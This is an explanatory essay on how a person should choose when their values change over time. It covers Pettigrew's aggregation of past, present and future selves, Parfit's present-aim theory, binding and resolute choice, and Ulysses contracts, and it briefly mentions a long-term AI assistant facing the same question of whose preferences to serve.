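# Aggregating the preferences of a person's past, present and future selves

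## One person with several sets of values

Decision theorists study how a person should choose, given their beliefs and values, and usually treat those values as fixed. But a person's values can change, sometimes slowly with age and sometimes as a result of the choice itself. An option can then look right by the values a person has when choosing and wrong by the values they have ten years later. Philosophers and economists disagree about which values should govern such a choice. Some favor the values of the self who chooses, some favor those of the self who lives with the result, and others would combine the values of every self into a single score, much as a society might combine the wishes of its members.

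In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018) came to the problem through his own decision about whether to adopt a child, which he had struggled with for more than a decade. He valued time with friends and activities outside work, and a child would leave less room for both. But he had watched friends and colleagues become parents, and for some of them, time with their child had moved from below time with friends to above it, though they liked their friends as much as before. He thought the same might well happen to him. By his present values, he would lose a good deal by adopting, but a parent's life would suit the values he might acquire much better.

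### Expected utility

The standard theory of rational choice, expected utility theory, works with two ingredients. A credence is a degree of belief, running from 0 (certainty that something is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). A utility is a number for how strongly a person values an outcome, all things considered, and a person's utility function is the full list of such numbers, one for each possible outcome. To score an option, the person takes the utility of each outcome it might lead to, multiplies it by their credence that this outcome will follow if they choose the option, and adds up the results:

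expected utility of option *a* = Σ (credence in state *s*, supposing *a*) × (utility of *a* in state *s*)

The rational choice is the option with the highest total. In a tie, either will do.

Suppose someone is deciding whether to carry an umbrella on a walk, and her credence in rain is 0.4. She assigns utility 10 to a dry walk without the umbrella, 8 to a dry walk with it, 6 to a wet walk with it, and 0 to a wet walk without it. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 8 = 7.2, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6, so she should take it. If her credence in rain were below 0.25, she should leave it at home.

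The utilities come from her attitude to gambles, by a method that goes back to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. One assigns any two numbers to the worst and best outcomes, here 0 and 10, and then finds, for each other outcome, the gamble between those two that she considers exactly as good. If she values a wet walk under the umbrella as much as a 60 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 40 per cent chance of the worst, its utility is 6. Other end points would work equally well, just as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. This freedom is harmless for one person at one time, but it becomes a serious difficulty when two different sets of values have to share a scale.

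If the walker stops minding the wet, a soaking rates 5 instead of 0. Her beliefs about the weather haven't changed, but leaving the umbrella behind now scores 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 8, so she should leave it. Expected utility theory gives a sensible answer for each set of values separately. But a person has several utility functions over a lifetime and the formula takes only one, so it doesn't determine what the walker should do if she has the first set of values while packing and knows she will have the second by the time it rains.

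Pettigrew credits the philosopher Sarah Moss with pressing the objection that a person's present utilities already cover everything that matters to them now, including how much they care about what they used to want or will come to want, so they have no separate decision to make about how to weigh those wants. Whether the objection works depends on what utilities are. Some theorists hold that utilities merely summarise more basic preferences among options, and Pettigrew concedes that the objection succeeds on this view. But he takes utilities to be real states of mind, strengths of desire that produce hope, disappointment and action. If he is right, someone can know exactly how much they now want a child and still not know how much their later self's wants should count.

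### What a self is

The word *self* here means a person during a period in which their values stay the same. Pettigrew (2021) points out in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that such a self can last from one change of preferences to the next, possibly for years. Where values change gradually, no sharp line separates one self from another, and the number of selves in a life depends partly on how finely one describes it.

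Speaking of different selves in this sense does not imply any view about personal identity, the question of what makes someone the same person over time. A new parent has the same birth certificate and debts as before. Some philosophers do make claims about identity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes a "replacement model" on which the earlier agent literally ceases to exist when a new set of core preferences takes over. It also reports a milder proposal by the philosopher Chan, on which the person remains metaphysically the same but takes on a different practical identity, made up of core preferences, life goals and ways of dealing with the world. The problem of choice arises on either view.

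Pettigrew treats a person as a collective of selves, in which the present self makes decisions on behalf of all the others. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a 2021 blog post for Open for Debate, he places this picture in a long tradition that includes David Hume and, on some contested readings, the Buddhist doctrine that there is no unchanging self. The difficulty remains even for someone who rejects this picture and believes in a single enduring soul, because that soul still wants different things at twenty and at sixty.

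### Which changes raise the problem

Much of what people call a change of heart is only a change of belief. If a forecast raises the walker's credence in rain from 0.1 to 0.4, she will reach for the umbrella, but what she wants hasn't changed. Expected utility theory handles this easily, since she takes account of the evidence and uses her new credence. Pettigrew explains why values need different treatment. All of a person's selves are trying to form true beliefs about the same world, so the other selves have no grounds for complaint once the present self has taken account of whatever evidence their beliefs provide. Values have no such common target, unless there is a single correct set of them, so a present self who learns what a later self will want but acts only on present wants has given the later self's values no weight.

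Many important choices involve two kinds of change at once, which L. A. Paul named in the book *Transformative Experience* (2014). An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something they could not have learned without having it, and personally transformative if it changes their core preferences, their goals or their way of moving through the world. Tasting durian for the first time is only epistemically transformative. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, other people's descriptions of the fruit do not convey what it is like or how one will value it. Becoming a parent, Paul's central case, is transformative in both ways. Paul's strict usage requires both, though the term also has looser uses. Paul argues that nobody can assign a utility in advance to an epistemically transformative experience, because they cannot know what it will be like. This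 objection is separate from the problem of changing values. Personal transformation would cause trouble even for a person who could foresee everything, because they would still have to choose between two sets of values.

Edna Ullmann-Margalit (2006) had written about such choices eight years earlier, in *Big Decisions*. She compared decision theory to Newtonian physics, which holds for middle-sized objects but breaks down for the very small and the very large. Decision theory, she suggested, likewise fits ordinary decisions and may fail at the extremes. A big decision, in her sense, is "core-affecting", meaning that it reshapes a person's central beliefs and desires, and "irrevocable", meaning that there is no easy way back. She tells of a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring after having theirs. He eventually had a child, became boring in just the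 way he had predicted, and was happy. She calls him Old Person before the change and New Person after it. Old Person preferred not to have New Person's preferences, while New Person approved of having them. Asking whether he chose rightly therefore raises the question of which of the two should judge. She, too, avoided any claim about personal identity, and preferred to speak of "personality identity".

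Pettigrew gives an example of a short-lived change in preferences. At one o'clock, someone at work would most like to spend five minutes on social media, would next prefer none, and would least like to spend thirty. Once online, the same person ranks thirty minutes first and none last, but by 1:31 the original ranking has returned. Most people readily side with the one o'clock preferences. They are much less ready to side with the earlier preferences when the change is lasting and comes from something as profound as parenthood.

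Temptation may not change a person's values at all. Economists often model it as a brief switch of preferences, and Pettigrew's 2021 essay lists it among the kinds of preference change, but his earlier book argues against that reading. A tempted person feels torn, which would be odd if their values had switched and their actions now matched them. On his account, the person keeps their values, and something else, such as a craving, interferes with acting on them. If he is right, temptation is a poor guide to the case of the hesitant parent, whose new values are as much their own as the old ones were.

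People bring about some of these changes knowingly, as when they have a child or move to a country with different customs. Others happen to them. A diagnosis of serious illness can suddenly reorder someone's values, and many people drift to the political right or left as they age. Carel and Kidd (2019) argue in *Expanding transformative experience* that people are exposed to transformative experiences because human life is vulnerable and dependent, and that many such experiences build up gradually, without a dramatic event.

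A change in a person's values can make a choice hard even when the choice doesn't cause the change. In one of Pettigrew's cases, a man called Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity after he retires. He wants to sign now, but knows that by then he will prefer to give the money to his children. His values will change in the same way whether or not he signs, so his later self would judge both options by the same set of values. When the choice itself causes the change, there is no single later set of values to judge by, because each option leads to a later self with different values.

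### Aneri's two job offers

The main example in Pettigrew's book has this more difficult form. Aneri has been offered a place on a police training programme and a post as a conservation officer with her local council. She now values conformity a little more than self-direction. The conservation job suits her fairly well because it largely involves following committees' protocols but leaves her some discretion. Police work would leave her very little, and with her present values she would find it frustrating. But she knows that people tend to adopt the values of their workplace, and that as a police officer she would probably come to value conformity much more. Pettigrew cites research by the social psychologist Anat Bardi and colleagues in support of this, although the example requires only that Aneri expects it.

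Pettigrew puts numbers on the case, assuming for the moment that one scale can measure the values of all her selves.

| | Utility of the police life | Utility of the conservation life |
|---|---|---|
| Past self | 3 | 5 |
| Present self | 3 | 5 |
| Later self, if she joins the police | 10 | 1 |
| Later self, if she takes the conservation job | 3 | 5 |

If Aneri joins the police, her past, present and later selves value that life at 3, 3 and 10. If she takes the conservation job, her values never change, and the figures are 5, 5 and 5. Her past and present selves are strictly one self, since they have the same values, but listing them separately lets us give the past a different importance from the present. The figures exaggerate the story a little, because 10 is twice 5, whereas Pettigrew says the police life would fit Aneri's later values only "very slightly better" than conservation fits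 her current ones.

Aneri cannot decide between police work and conservation by asking whether she will be glad of her choice, because she will be glad either way. If she joins the police, she will prefer that life by 10 to 1, and if she goes into conservation, she will prefer that life by 5 to 3.

She could follow one of three rules. If she follows the present-self rule, she chooses by the values she has at the moment of choice and takes the conservation job, by 5 to 3. If she follows the future-self rule, she chooses by the values she will have when she lives through the consequences or looks back on them. She then joins the police, by 10 to 5, if she compares how each later self would value its own life. If she follows the aggregate rule, which Pettigrew defends and calls the Aggregate Utility Solution, she gives each self a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights summing to 1, and chooses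 by the weighted average of their utilities, so her choice depends on the weights.

Anyone who acts for another person over many years must also decide how to weigh that person's present and future preferences. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2023) imagines a government that steers a citizen towards adopting a child, although the citizen currently prefers to remain child-free. The citizen later becomes a devoted parent and is glad to have been steered. An AI assistant that managed someone's correspondence, diary and job applications for a decade would face a similar choice. It could act on what the person wants today, what they will probably want later, or some mixture of the two, and its own advice might help change what they want.

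## Attempts to find preferences that do not change

Aneri's choice is hard only if her values would differ from one job to the other. If some deeper preference stayed fixed while her others changed, she could choose by that one and would not need to weigh one self against another. Economists have looked for an underlying constant desire for something general, such as pleasure. Philosophers have also looked to what people want to want, and to facts outside the person about what is worth wanting.

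### Constant tastes, satisfied in new ways

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), the Chicago economists Stigler and Becker proposed that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. They argued that when people's behaviour changes, economists should look for a change in prices or incomes, both broadly defined, rather than settle for the explanation that their tastes changed.

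Stigler and Becker argue that people use goods, time and skill to produce the things they ultimately want. Take someone who listens to more good music the more of it she hears. Alfred Marshall, the Victorian economist, had described this as a strengthening taste. Stigler and Becker reply that her desire for musical appreciation has not changed, but practice has made her better at listening. Appreciation now takes her less time to produce, so she consumes more of it. A heroin user's desire for euphoria is also constant, but each dose makes later euphoria harder to produce. If his demand for euphoria falls only a little as it becomes harder to produce, he will take more heroin and get less euphoria from it.

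Stigler and Becker offered the idea that tastes do not change as a hypothesis about the world that nobody could prove directly, and asked readers to judge it by how much it explained. Assuming stable tastes is useful because almost any puzzling behaviour could otherwise be explained as a change of taste. But a model can fit what people do without describing what goes on in their minds. Heroin acts on the brain, and it would be surprising if it made euphoria harder to achieve without changing the user's desires.

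The idea can also be used to advise someone making a choice. The argument is that behind every apparent change of values there is something the person values throughout, and only the things that supply it have changed. The person should therefore choose whatever will supply the most of it over their life. The weakest premise is that a constant value lies behind every apparent change, not just some.

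Some cases fit the idea that an unchanging preference lies beneath the changing ones very well. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Erik can pay an extra £50 into his pension scheme this month and receive a free trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip now, but he probably won't at ninety. He would be foolish to base the decision on what he enjoys today, because he wants physical pleasure at both ages and the rides probably won't give him any by then. Pettigrew's brother, who loathed broccoli, once joked that he didn't want to learn to like it, because then he would end up eating it, and he hated it. The joke works because everyone can see that pleasure is what matters, and that he would get it from broccoli once he liked it.

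It is much harder to say what stays constant when someone becomes a parent. Pettigrew returns to the example of adoption in a later essay and cannot find a counterpart to physical pleasure. He cannot identify a single thing that he would want throughout, and that he would get from friends before adopting and from a child afterwards.

The most natural candidate for a preference that Aneri always keeps is the preference for getting whatever she prefers at the time. To apply it, she asks how well each moment of a possible life satisfies the preferences she will have then, and adds up the results. By this rule she should join the police, because police work will suit her later values better than conservation suits her present ones. She should do so however drastically her values would change, and Pettigrew objects that this pays too little attention to what she values now. Someone who would accept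 any change that left them better satisfied can hardly be said to value much at present.

The rule also goes wrong for Chinara, a would-be novelist. While writing, she would badly want to have finished a novel but care little for the writing itself. Once she had finished, she would no longer care about having written one. She would never get what she wanted at the time she wanted it, so the rule gives the whole project no value, although spending years working towards something one values seems rational. Pettigrew would accept a repaired rule, in which the self at each moment judges the whole life rather than just that moment. But the judgments being summed then change over time, and the proposal becomes a form of aggregation that gives every moment equal weight.

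### Preferences about preferences

Giang values seriousness in books, films, work and conversation, and sees no value in frivolity. He could join in when his friends joke, and would enjoy it, but he thinks joking is a waste of time. Still, he would like to value seriousness slightly less and frivolity slightly more, as his friend Gail does, and he is sure that his preferences would gradually come to match hers if he spent more time with her.

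Giang's preference for serious conversation is a first-order preference, and his wish to care less about seriousness is a second-order one, a preference about which preferences to have. There can be higher orders too. For example, someone who enjoys reality television may wish to enjoy Handel instead, and may dislike the snobbery of that wish. Under the proposal Pettigrew calls the Utility of Utility Solution, a person whose first-order preferences may change should use their higher-order preferences to decide which first-order preferences count. This implies that Giang should see more of Gail, which Pettigrew thinks is the right answer in this case.

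Pettigrew credits Ullmann-Margalit with something close to this proposal, but her own writing is more cautious. In *Big Decisions* she supposes that second-order preferences are crucial to understanding the man who feared that fatherhood would make him boring, but she doesn't use them to settle whether he chose rightly. *Opting*, her essay from the mid-1980s, describes a big decision as the exchange of one "rationality base" for another. A rationality base is the set of beliefs and desires used to judge whether a person's actions are rational, and the chooser can reason only from the present one. She leaves open whether anyone can make such a decision reasonably. She suggests breaking it into small, reversible steps where possible, for example by living with someone before marrying them.

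The proposal can take two forms. A person might choose the option that leads to the first-order preferences they would most like to have. Or they might score each option by every set of first-order utilities they could come to have, multiply each score by the second-order utility of having that set, and add up the results. The two forms can lead to different choices. Suppose a woman now rates adopting a child at 2 and remaining child-free at 9, and as a parent would rate them at 6 and 5. She assigns a second-order utility of 4 to having her present values and 5 to having a parent's. On the first form, she should adopt, because she would rather have a parent's values. On the second, adopting scores 4 × 2 + 5 × 6 = 38 and remaining child-free scores 4 × 9 + 5 × 5 = 61, so she should remain child-free.

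The weighted version also has a technical flaw. The zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, so she could subtract 4 from both second-order utilities without changing what she prefers. The scores would then be 6 for adopting and 5 for remaining child-free, so she should adopt after all.

Both versions depend on second-order preferences staying the same, but these often change too. A child-free person may be glad to want that life, then become a parent and be equally glad to want the new one. Alternatively, each self might wish for the other's preferences. In either case, the person must decide which self's second-order preferences to follow. If they turn to third-order preferences, the same question can arise again, and few people have any preferences beyond that level.

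The other weak premise is that second-order preferences have authority over first-order ones. When Giang notices that his first-order and second-order preferences clash, he can make them agree by learning to enjoy frivolity or by no longer wishing that he did. Pettigrew compares him to someone who believes that the temperature is below 15°C and also disbelieves that it is below 30°C. This person must give up one of the two attitudes, but logic alone does not determine which. Similarly, a preference does not take priority merely because it is about another preference.

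Defenders might say that reflecting on preferences tends to improve them. Reflection can expose confusion, as when someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. But if a person's preferences are coherent both before and after reflection, it is unclear what improvement would mean, since the answer may depend on whether we judge by the old values or the new ones.

### One correct set of values

Another way to end the conflict is to exclude one set of preferences. Some decision theorists do this by appealing to a "true self", mostly to explain temptation. On this view, the urge to stay online is less central to the person than the wish to get back to work, so it should not count. This is plausible for urges but much less so for parenthood, where the argument would have to assume that either the child-free preferences or the parental ones are not really the person's own. Both can be settled, sincere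 and connected to everything else in the person's life.

A more ambitious view finds the standard outside the person. On what Pettigrew calls the One True Utility Solution, which he associates with the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood, there are facts about how valuable each outcome is, and a person's desires reflect their beliefs about those facts. The utility that someone assigns to an outcome is an average of the values it might objectively have:

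utility of an outcome = Σ (credence that *V* is the correct utility function) × (utility of the outcome according to *V*)

On this view, an apparent change of values is actually a change of belief. Many new parents describe their own change this way, saying that holding their baby for the first time taught them the importance of family.

If they are right, the person can treat a later self's values as evidence. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle is a rule for later beliefs. It requires a person's credence now to equal the average of the credences they might have later, weighted by how likely each one is. If someone is certain that tomorrow she will be either 60 or 70 per cent confident of rain on Saturday, and thinks the two equally likely, she should be 65 per cent confident today. The rationale is that her later self will know everything she knows now, and more.

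Pettigrew uses the case of Effie to show what this would do for changing values. Effie is twenty and indifferent about joining the army. She thinks a soldier's life is equally likely to be worth 9 or 1, and she is sure that a civilian life is worth 5, so both options score 5. She expects that by thirty, whether or not she enlists, she will be 90 per cent sure of one of the two values for a soldier's life. She will then rate that life at either 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 or 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. She thinks these ratings equally likely, and their average is 5, the same as her rating now, so she has no conflict between selves to resolve. Pettigrew proves that this agreement holds in general, as long as the person follows the Reflection Principle and takes the facts about value to be independent of the other facts that bear on the choice.

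Aneri, however, can predict how her values will change if she joins the police, and Fernando expects to favour his children over charity once he retires. If they treated their values as beliefs, both would violate the principle. But the principle has exceptions. Someone who has just eaten magic mushrooms may know that in ten minutes she will be confident that she is floating in outer space, but this gives her no reason to believe it now. One could limit the principle to later beliefs that are rational and arise in a rational way, but even this version is too strong. Suppose any credence between 0.44 and 0.47 in a stock market crash is reasonable given the evidence, and an investor expects to drift from 0.45 to 0.46 over two hours without learning anything. Her later credence will be as reasonable as her present one but no better informed, so she need not adopt it in advance.

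How far someone should move towards another opinion depends on how well it indicates the truth. Pettigrew borrows an example from Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec in which ten people judge the same evidence. On each question, nine of them agree and are right and the tenth is wrong, but who is wrong changes unpredictably. Each person therefore starts out 90 per cent confident in their own answer. Suppose one of them asks another member, chosen at random, who disagrees. The chance that the asker is right and has met the one dissenter is 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1. The chance that the asker is wrong is also 0.1, and in that case all nine others disagree. The asker's confidence should therefore fall to 50 per cent. If the other member had agreed, it should have risen to 100 per cent. The same reasoning would apply if the nine others were the asker's own later selves.

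It does not carry over to desires if, as subjectivists hold, basic values, unlike beliefs, don't have to match any independent facts. Pettigrew compares the chooser to someone who decides for a group. If the members differ only in their beliefs, she can learn from theirs and then fairly act on her own. But if they want different things, learning what they want and then acting on her own wishes isn't enough. Fernando's partner, Franklin, faces this problem with his later self. He can pledge a tenth of his pension to health charities or to educational ones. He now prefers health, expects to prefer education by the time he retires, and thinks both preferences are reasonable. For a subjectivist, his later preference is evidence about what he will want, but not about which kind of charity is better.

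An objectivist can fairly reply that this assumes the point in dispute. If one cause really is more valuable, then Franklin's later view is a second opinion on a question of fact. He can keep his own view, defer to the later one or settle somewhere between them, depending on how reliable he thinks each is. He can then choose by his revised beliefs, without assigning weights to his different selves. This answers the problem completely, and it allows that parents who say they learned something may be right.

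The weakest premise is that there are enough facts about value to determine a single correct utility function. Most people accept some such facts, such as that the destruction of the world would be worse than a scratched finger. But the function would also require facts about whether self-direction is better than conformity, or particle physics better than playing in a band, and exactly how much better. Pettigrew finds this implausible and rejects the view for that reason. A more modest objectivism, with facts about only the clearer cases, is easier to believe, but it would probably not rank Aneri's two careers.

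One can also idealise a person's preferences without appealing to objective value, by asking what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts and had thought them through. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, consider this as a goal for AI systems that assist someone over a long period. They regard it as a partial solution, because it works for people who are mistaken about the facts or still finding out what they like, but gives no guidance when a person's informed preferences change through drift, deliberate effort, a transformative experience or adaptation to oppressive or addictive surroundings. In those cases, they point out, the later preferences are no more informed or rational than the earlier ones. Aneri already knows what both jobs involve and how police work would change her. Even if she knew every other relevant fact, she could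 still prefer conservation today and the police after some years as an officer.

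## Letting the self who chooses decide

If nothing Aneri values stays fixed, and no fact about value ranks her two careers, she could choose by the values she has now. Under the present-self rule, a person takes the option with the highest expected utility, calculated from their credences and utilities at the moment of choice. Aneri should therefore take the conservation job, because she now gives it 5 and the police life 3. The 10 she would give the police life as an officer doesn't enter the calculation. If she cares now about being contented later, her 3 for the police life already reflects that.

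### Each self in turn, or one self for good

After a person's values change, the rule could mean either that each self decides when its turn comes or that one early self's values govern permanently. Suppose the conservation job falls through, Aneri joins the police, and some years later the council offers her the post again. By then she rates police work at 10 and conservation at 1. She should stay where she is if each self decides in its turn, but resign if her original values govern permanently, because she used to prefer conservation by 5 to 3.

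Fixing one self's values for good is hard to defend, partly because it is unclear which self to pick. Aneri at thirty is a later self than Aneri at eighteen but an earlier self than Aneri at fifty. In *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, Viganò (2023) also objects on moral grounds that an earlier self has more power over a later one than the reverse only because of the direction of time, which does not give its principles greater worth. Viganò therefore grants each later self a "right to an open present", adapted from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's idea that children have a right to an open future. A later self with different core principles may veto the plans it inherits, and would be inauthentic if it carried out plans it did not share.

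Viganò's theory also limits what the present self may do. A young athlete may train for a professional career but must also get some general education, in case a later self wants another life. Under the present-self rule, an athlete who did not care about schooling, either now or for the future, could skip it.

### Why present values might have authority

One argument for the rule starts from the premise that a desire can motivate a person only while they have it. Telling Aneri that she would come to love police work will sway her only if she already cares about what she would come to love. Any case for deferring to a later self must therefore appeal to something she values now, so in acting on it she would still be acting on her present values.

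This argument explains where Aneri's motivation must come from, but leaves open whose utilities she should add up. A judge may be motivated entirely by her own wish to be fair and still decide a case on the parties' claims. Similarly, a present wish to be fair to all her selves could motivate Aneri to count her later self's 10.

Another argument is that acting on values one doesn't have is alienating. Pettigrew borrows it from the philosopher Peter Railton's discussion of utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise everyone's welfare impartially. A person may share few memories, beliefs or values with their self in fifty years. If they must count that self's wishes equally with their own, the resulting instructions will seem to come from a stranger. Railton could answer that morality should take people beyond their personal point of view. Pettigrew thinks this answer is unavailable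 here, because it is neither immoral nor confused to want a theory of one's own choices to respect one's own point of view. Since the argument is only against equal weights, it supports giving the present self extra weight, which is how Pettigrew uses it, but doesn't require giving the other selves none.

### Parfit's present-aim theory

Parfit (1984) gives the fullest defence of letting the present self decide, in *Reasons and Persons*. His present-aim theory has three versions. On the instrumental version, a person has most reason to do whatever would best fulfil their present desires. The deliberative version replaces these with the desires they would have now if they knew the relevant facts and were thinking clearly. Parfit prefers the critical version, on which some desires are irrational in themselves and give no reason to act, while others may be rationally required. He imagines a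 man who cares about his pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild pain on Wednesday. He has made no mistake of fact, but on the critical version his preference is irrational.

The theory can still favour far-sighted choices, because people's present desires include desires about their future. Suppose someone is in agony that will end for good in a minute. They can press a button to stop it at once, but it will then return within a few minutes and last for fifty years. A person who cared only about their present state of mind would press the button. Most people in agony also want, at that moment, to avoid fifty years of it, so by their present desires they should not press it.

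Parfit argues mainly against the self-interest theory, on which each person should make their own life as a whole go as well as possible. This requires equal concern for every part of that life. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now." He allowed people to discount what is uncertain, but not what is merely distant. He also thought that this impartiality was the most prominent element in the ordinary idea of rationally pursuing pleasure. Scheffler (2021) replies in *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future* that Sidgwick was almost certainly wrong about the ordinary idea, because most people have robust preferences that conflict with such impartiality. In one of Parfit's examples, a patient would rather have suffered for several hours yesterday than suffer for one hour later today.

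Parfit objects that the self-interest theory lets reasons depend on who is acting but not on when. A self-interested person can justify giving strangers' desires less weight than her own by saying that those desires are not hers. But someone who ignores a desire they will have in twenty years can similarly say that it is not theirs now. Parfit sees no ground for accepting the first answer while rejecting the second. He concludes that the tenable positions are morality and the present-aim theory, since only these treat "I" and "now" alike.

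A natural reply, which Parfit grants some force, is that every later time will one day be "now" for me, but no other person will ever be me. *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality* (Brink 2010) argues from this difference that compensation makes sacrifice within a life rational in a way that sacrifice between lives is not. Someone who sits through an unpleasant dental appointment is compensated by the later benefit, but they would get no such compensation if they suffered for the sake of a stranger's teeth.

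The dental patient, however, wants healthy teeth at both times. Thomas Nagel, who had defended neutrality between times, raised a harder case. A young man values sex, spontaneity, frequent risks and strong emotions, and expects that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. If he regards both sets of values as mere preferences, he has a prudential reason to keep a path to respectability open. But he may think his future values worthless, and then it is doubtful that gaining status would compensate him for anything.

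Parfit thinks neutrality plainly fails here, because values that rest on judgments resemble beliefs. Just as nobody can sincerely say, "This is true, but I don't now believe it," nobody can give equal weight to an ideal they accept and one they find contemptible. If a person foresees a particular change in their ideals and thinks it will be an improvement, they have in effect changed their mind already, so they don't need to defer to a wiser later self.

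Brink answers that the choice should depend on how good the competing ideals are. If the later ideals are worthwhile and the present ones worthless, a person has reason to serve the later ones, even if they cannot yet see it. If both are worthwhile, as when an athletic career threatens a later profession, the person should pursue the first while keeping the second open. Where no compromise is possible, they might flip a coin. He adds that people can often avoid the conflict. If Aneri takes the conservation job, she never becomes the officer who would have wanted something else.

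Brink's answer depends on facts about the worth of ideals, and such facts may be too coarse to rank conformity against self-direction. Parfit's argument is also limited, because it applies best to changes that a person would regard as changes of mind about what is worthwhile. Aneri may regard the police officer's values as reasonable ones that she happens not to share, rather than as mistaken. In that case, the comparison with belief doesn't rule out giving them some weight.

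### When successive selves undo each other's work

Nagel also objected that if only present desires count, a person can have reason to lay traps for their own future self, who will have reason to dismantle them, and Parfit accepts this. A person who always acts on present desires may even fulfil fewer of their desires at each time than they would by taking a longer view. But the present-aim theory is about what is rational at a given time, and each self succeeds by that standard. Parfit compares these selves to a community of self-interested people, who would all do better if they were less selfish, although each is doing the best they can for themselves.

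Pettigrew illustrates the cost with theatre tickets. A friend has a spare ticket for *Hamilton* and one for *In the Heights*, both for this evening. In the morning you prefer *Hamilton*, so you pay, say, £5 for it instead of taking the other ticket for free. By the afternoon you prefer *In the Heights*, so you pay another £5 to swap. You have now spent £10 on a ticket you could have had for free.

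Some economists conclude that changing preferences are irrational. Pettigrew disagrees, because no other set of preferences would do better in every situation. If you had preferred *In the Heights* all day, you would have saved £10, but if there had been no chance to swap, you would have chosen worse by your actual morning preferences. Pettigrew is right that being open to such losses doesn't prove a preference irrational. Still, both your morning and afternoon selves would rather have *In the Heights* free than pay £10 for it. If you know in the morning that you will swap, you can avoid the loss by taking *In the Heights* straight away.

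### Five minutes on social media

Foresight achieves less in cases of temptation. In Pettigrew's case of the worker who wants a short break online, the preferences change as follows, with ">" meaning "preferred to":

| Time | Preferences after logging on | Preferences without logging on |
|---|---|---|
| 1:00 (before the choice) | 5 minutes > none > 30 minutes | 5 minutes > none > 30 minutes |
| 1:05 | 30 minutes > 5 minutes > none | 5 minutes > none > 30 minutes |
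| 1:31 | 5 minutes > none > 30 minutes | 5 minutes > none > 30 minutes |

The worker can get the five minutes only by logging on, but will then stay for thirty. Each choice follows the worker's preferences at the time, but the result is the one the worker ranks last at both 1:00 and 1:31.

One of several remedies decision theorists have proposed is **sophisticated choice**, in which the worker predicts what they will do later and treats it as a fact about the world. Logging on will lead to thirty minutes online, so the options at one o'clock are thirty minutes or none, and the worker stays offline. This avoids the worst outcome but cannot achieve the best one.

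**Binding** adds an earlier step. At 12:59 the worker installs an app that will log them off after five minutes. They then log on and get their five minutes, minus the money or effort the app takes. This is worthwhile if they still prefer the result to staying offline. But they don't get quite what they most wanted, and the 1:05 self loses the option it would have chosen. Pettigrew points out that many philosophers regard removing such options as a loss of autonomy. Whether it is one here depends on whose autonomy matters. The 1:05 self has less control, but the whole person may have more, because they have arranged their afternoon in a way they mostly endorse.

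In **resolute choice**, the worker needs no device. At one o'clock they plan to log on for five minutes, and at 1:05 they keep to the plan and log off. This would secure the outcome they wanted, but it gives the 1:05 self no good reason to obey. On a gentler version, people should follow a plan only if they will consider it best throughout. No such plan exists here, since the 1:05 self prefers to stay logged on. On a stricter version, people must keep to whatever plan looked best at the start, so someone who had made a plan for their whole life could never rationally act on a new preference. Pettigrew asks why "the dead hand of the past" should have so much control.

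Sophisticated choice and binding let each self decide in its turn, whereas resolute choice comes close to letting one early self decide for good. Resolute choice seems harmless in the social-media case, where the original preferences soon return, but less so when preferences change lastingly. Suppose Aneri would most like to spend a year in the police and then move to conservation. A sophisticated Aneri predicts that she won't want to leave the police, so she goes straight into conservation. A resolute Aneri joins the police and after a year has to give up a life she rates at 10 for one she rates at 1, even though she would not come to regret staying.

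### The Russian nobleman

In Parfit's best-known case of one self binding another, a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to revoke it. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist, and of the man who asks as "his corrupted later self". In middle age he does ask, and says he releases her from the promise.

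Usually, the person who receives a promise can cancel it, whatever its content. Parfit compares this to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to ignore any later order to the contrary. If he later orders a retreat, they should retreat. There are exceptions when something clouds a person's judgment, as with an addict begging for cigarettes or Odysseus hearing the Sirens. But the middle-aged nobleman is thinking clearly. Parfit suggests that the nobleman's wife can still plausibly believe she is bound, because she made her promise to the young man she loved, and he is no longer there to release her.

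Brink doubts that a change of ideals can turn someone into a different person. If the young man had been replaced by someone else, prudence would give him no reason to consider that person's wishes. But the nobleman's life is continuous, and as long as he played a suitable part in reshaping his own ideals, both stages belong equally to him. People also improve themselves through great changes of character. A neo-Nazi who becomes tolerant is still the same person, so the welfare of his later self is his concern.

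The case may also be persuasive partly because of the peasants. Many readers will think they should have the land whatever the nobleman wants. We can test this by reversing the ideals. Suppose a callous young heir makes his wife promise never to let him give land away, and in middle age he becomes generous. Few people would want her to refuse him. If so, we sympathize with the young nobleman in Parfit's version at least partly because of his cause, and not because the earlier self has priority. Fernando's plan to bind his pension to charity raises a similar difficulty, though it involves no promise to anyone else.

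### Ulysses contracts in psychiatry

Some people with episodic mental illnesses make an arrangement like the one Odysseus made with his crew, called a Ulysses contract or self-binding directive. While well, they ask to be treated during a future episode, even if they refuse treatment then. Someone with bipolar disorder might ask to be admitted to hospital at the first signs of mania, before they spend their savings.

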